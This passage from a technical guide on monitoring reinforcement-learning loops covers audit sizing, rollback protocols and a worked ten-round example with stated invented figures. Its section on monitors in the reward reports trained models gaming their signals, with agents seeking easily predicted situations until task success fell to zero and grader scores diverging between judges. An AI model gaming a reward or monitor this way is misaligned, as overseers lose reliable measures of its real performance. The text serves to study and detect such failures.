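If a step takes five minutes and an audit takes two days, training would run for 576 steps during the audit. To stay within the tolerance, training has to pause at the alarm. Then $A=0$, and checking every 22 steps is enough. Checking every ten steps leaves time for a second check. If most of the loss comes in one step and the signal gives no warning, no checking interval will prevent it. Saving checkpoints often still limits how much good training a rollback discards.

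A model can also degrade early in a run. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning for 476 steps. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. The reward barely changed between steps 15 and 30 but had clearly risen by step 45.

A small audit is enough to detect damage this severe. Of 320 questions asked before and after training, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only four. The sample-size formula for shared prompts shows that about 15 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting such a loss. People can check that many within hours and save the larger audit for smaller declines.

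### When a monitor becomes part of the reward

Once a loop rewards a good reading on a monitor, the model can learn to produce that reading without doing the task well. In Wang's experiments, some agents received a small reward for improving their predictions of what they would see next. In the household tasks, prediction accuracy rose towards 100% while task success fell to zero, because the agents settled into situations that were easy to predict. Changing the training method for 50 steps did not restore a collapsed agent's performance.

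Making the reward ten times smaller didn't prevent the collapse. The training method subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt fails, the attempts differ mainly in the prediction reward $\lambda s_i$, where $\lambda$ sets its size. With $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ the mean and standard deviation of the prediction scores, the update uses

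$$\frac{\lambda s_i-\lambda\bar s}{\lambda\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s},$$

so $\lambda$ cancels. Without the division, success returned to about the level of ordinary training. A majority-vote loop could have the same problem when all its samples agree, because a small bonus for, say, varied wording would then be the only difference between them.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o mini's grades against lists of criteria in the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't used in the reward and costs about 20 times as much, both graded answers to separate test questions. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%. A fixed bias in either judge can't explain this divergence, but a bias that changed during training could.

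Removing one symptom of collapse may not help. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* reports that correcting an imbalance in the overall mix of answers, the symptom a fixed-answer alarm detects, did not prevent another kind of collapse or preserve accuracy.

These studies don't measure how well a signal predicted accuracy before and after it was added to the reward, so we don't know how much predictive value it lost. They are still good reason to keep monitors out of the reward and out of data selection. Developers also put selection pressure on a monitor, though more weakly, when they try many settings and keep the run with the fewest alarms.

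### A protocol for ten rounds

Suppose a company trains a model on engineering calculations, using majority votes, for ten rounds of 100 steps. Its experts can write 100 reference answers a day. All figures in this example are invented.

1. **Set data aside.** Reserve 400 anchor prompts with metamorphic follow-ups, 4,000 unlabelled prompts for audits and a labelled test of other skills. The loop never trains on any of these.
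2. **Measure the frozen control.** Put the starting model through the full evaluation several times to measure the noise, and again after every round. If its results change, the evaluation has changed.
3. **Fix the triggers.** Run the loop on a similar task with known answers, and set each trigger just outside the range of the healthy runs. Also store an independent model's answers to the anchor prompts.
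4. **Check every ten steps.** Save a checkpoint, then count truncated answers and the share of prompts that get the most common final answer. If either passes its limit, pause training and read some answers.
5. **Measure the anchor set after every round.** Record mutual information, metamorphic violations, disagreement with the independent model and KL divergence from the starting model.
6. **Audit** after any trigger, and after rounds 3, 6 and 10 regardless. Retest the other skills at the scheduled audits.

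The KL divergence in step 5 can be a poor guide to when to stop. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the loop's reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 while its scores on outside tasks collapsed. KL divergence from the previous round's model did not show how far the model had moved from the original. In a later round, it fell from 0.74 to 0.055 after the model had stopped learning.

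The triggers should come from the same model if possible, because those from another model may not transfer. He and colleagues found that under majority voting, some models collapse far sooner than others. By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that models of different sizes reached their best score at similar KL distances when trained on a fixed learned reward.

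The company plans for at most five audits and tests each at the 1% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop at a flip rate of 20%, an audit needs

$$N=\frac{0.20\,(2.326+0.842)^2}{0.05^2}\approx800$$

shared prompts. If the two checkpoints give different final answers on 25% of them, the experts write 200 reference answers, which takes two days. A loop that might need more audits can use the betting test instead.

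Each audit compares the current checkpoint with the best audited one, which at first is the starting model. The current checkpoint replaces the best one only if the audit shows a significant gain, so a slow decline can't lower the standard. In the table, $z$ is gains minus losses, divided by the square root of their sum, and a result is significant if $|z| > 2.33$.

| Round | Reason for the audit | Compared with | Gains | Losses | $z$ | Decision |
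| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Schedule | Start | 96 | 50 | 3.8 | Round 3 becomes the best checkpoint |
| 5 | More disagreement with the independent model | Round 3 | 66 | 52 | 1.3 | Continue |
| 6 | Schedule | Round 3 | 92 | 56 | 3.0 | Round 6 becomes the best checkpoint |
| 8 | Lower mutual information | Round 6 | 49 | 97 | −4.0 | Roll back to round 6 |
| 10 | Schedule | Round 6 | 68 | 60 | 0.7 | Keep round 6 |

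When the company rolls back, it restores the weights and the optimizer state, the record of past updates that the training software uses to scale new ones. It also discards all pseudo-labels from rounds 7 and 8. Repeating those rounds unchanged could lead to the same failure, so rounds 9 and 10 use a lower learning rate and easier problems. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a similar rollback for research agents. When entropy collapses, training resumes from the weights and optimizer state of the last checkpoint before the collapse, with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus.

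Before release, the experts also check a random sample of unanimous answers, because the audits skip prompts on which both checkpoints agree.

### Continuing when signals conflict

In round 5 of the example, disagreement with the independent model rose while the other signals stayed in their normal range. The trained model could have been getting worse, or it could have been becoming more accurate than the independent model. If the company doesn't use the new checkpoint, it can reasonably keep training during the audit, because it can still roll back.

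Let $p$ be the probability that the model is degrading, $G$ the value of the progress that a pause would delay, and $D$ the cost of training that a rollback would discard. Continuing is worthwhile if

$$(1-p)\,G>p\,D.$$

With $p=30\%$, this holds as long as $D$ is less than about 2.3 times $G$. The calculation changes if customers use the new checkpoint or another system trains on its outputs, because a rollback can't undo the resulting harm.

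In one common conflict, entropy falls and vote share rises, but mutual information holds steady and the model fails fewer required-change tests. Successful sharpening can produce this pattern, so training can reasonably continue until the next scheduled audit. Training should pause if many answers are truncated or the same answer appears on unrelated prompts, regardless of the other signals.

Stopping too readily can also reduce performance. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule that uses pessimistic assumptions about the true reward to decide when to stop training. The rule sometimes stopped when further training would have increased the true reward, and its potential benefit was larger where overoptimization was worse. In one of Lin's three-campaign tests, an automatic rule that shortened or rejected campaigns after an apparent collapse reacted too often. Training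 with the rule ended with a pass rate of 15.7%, compared with 22.5% without it.
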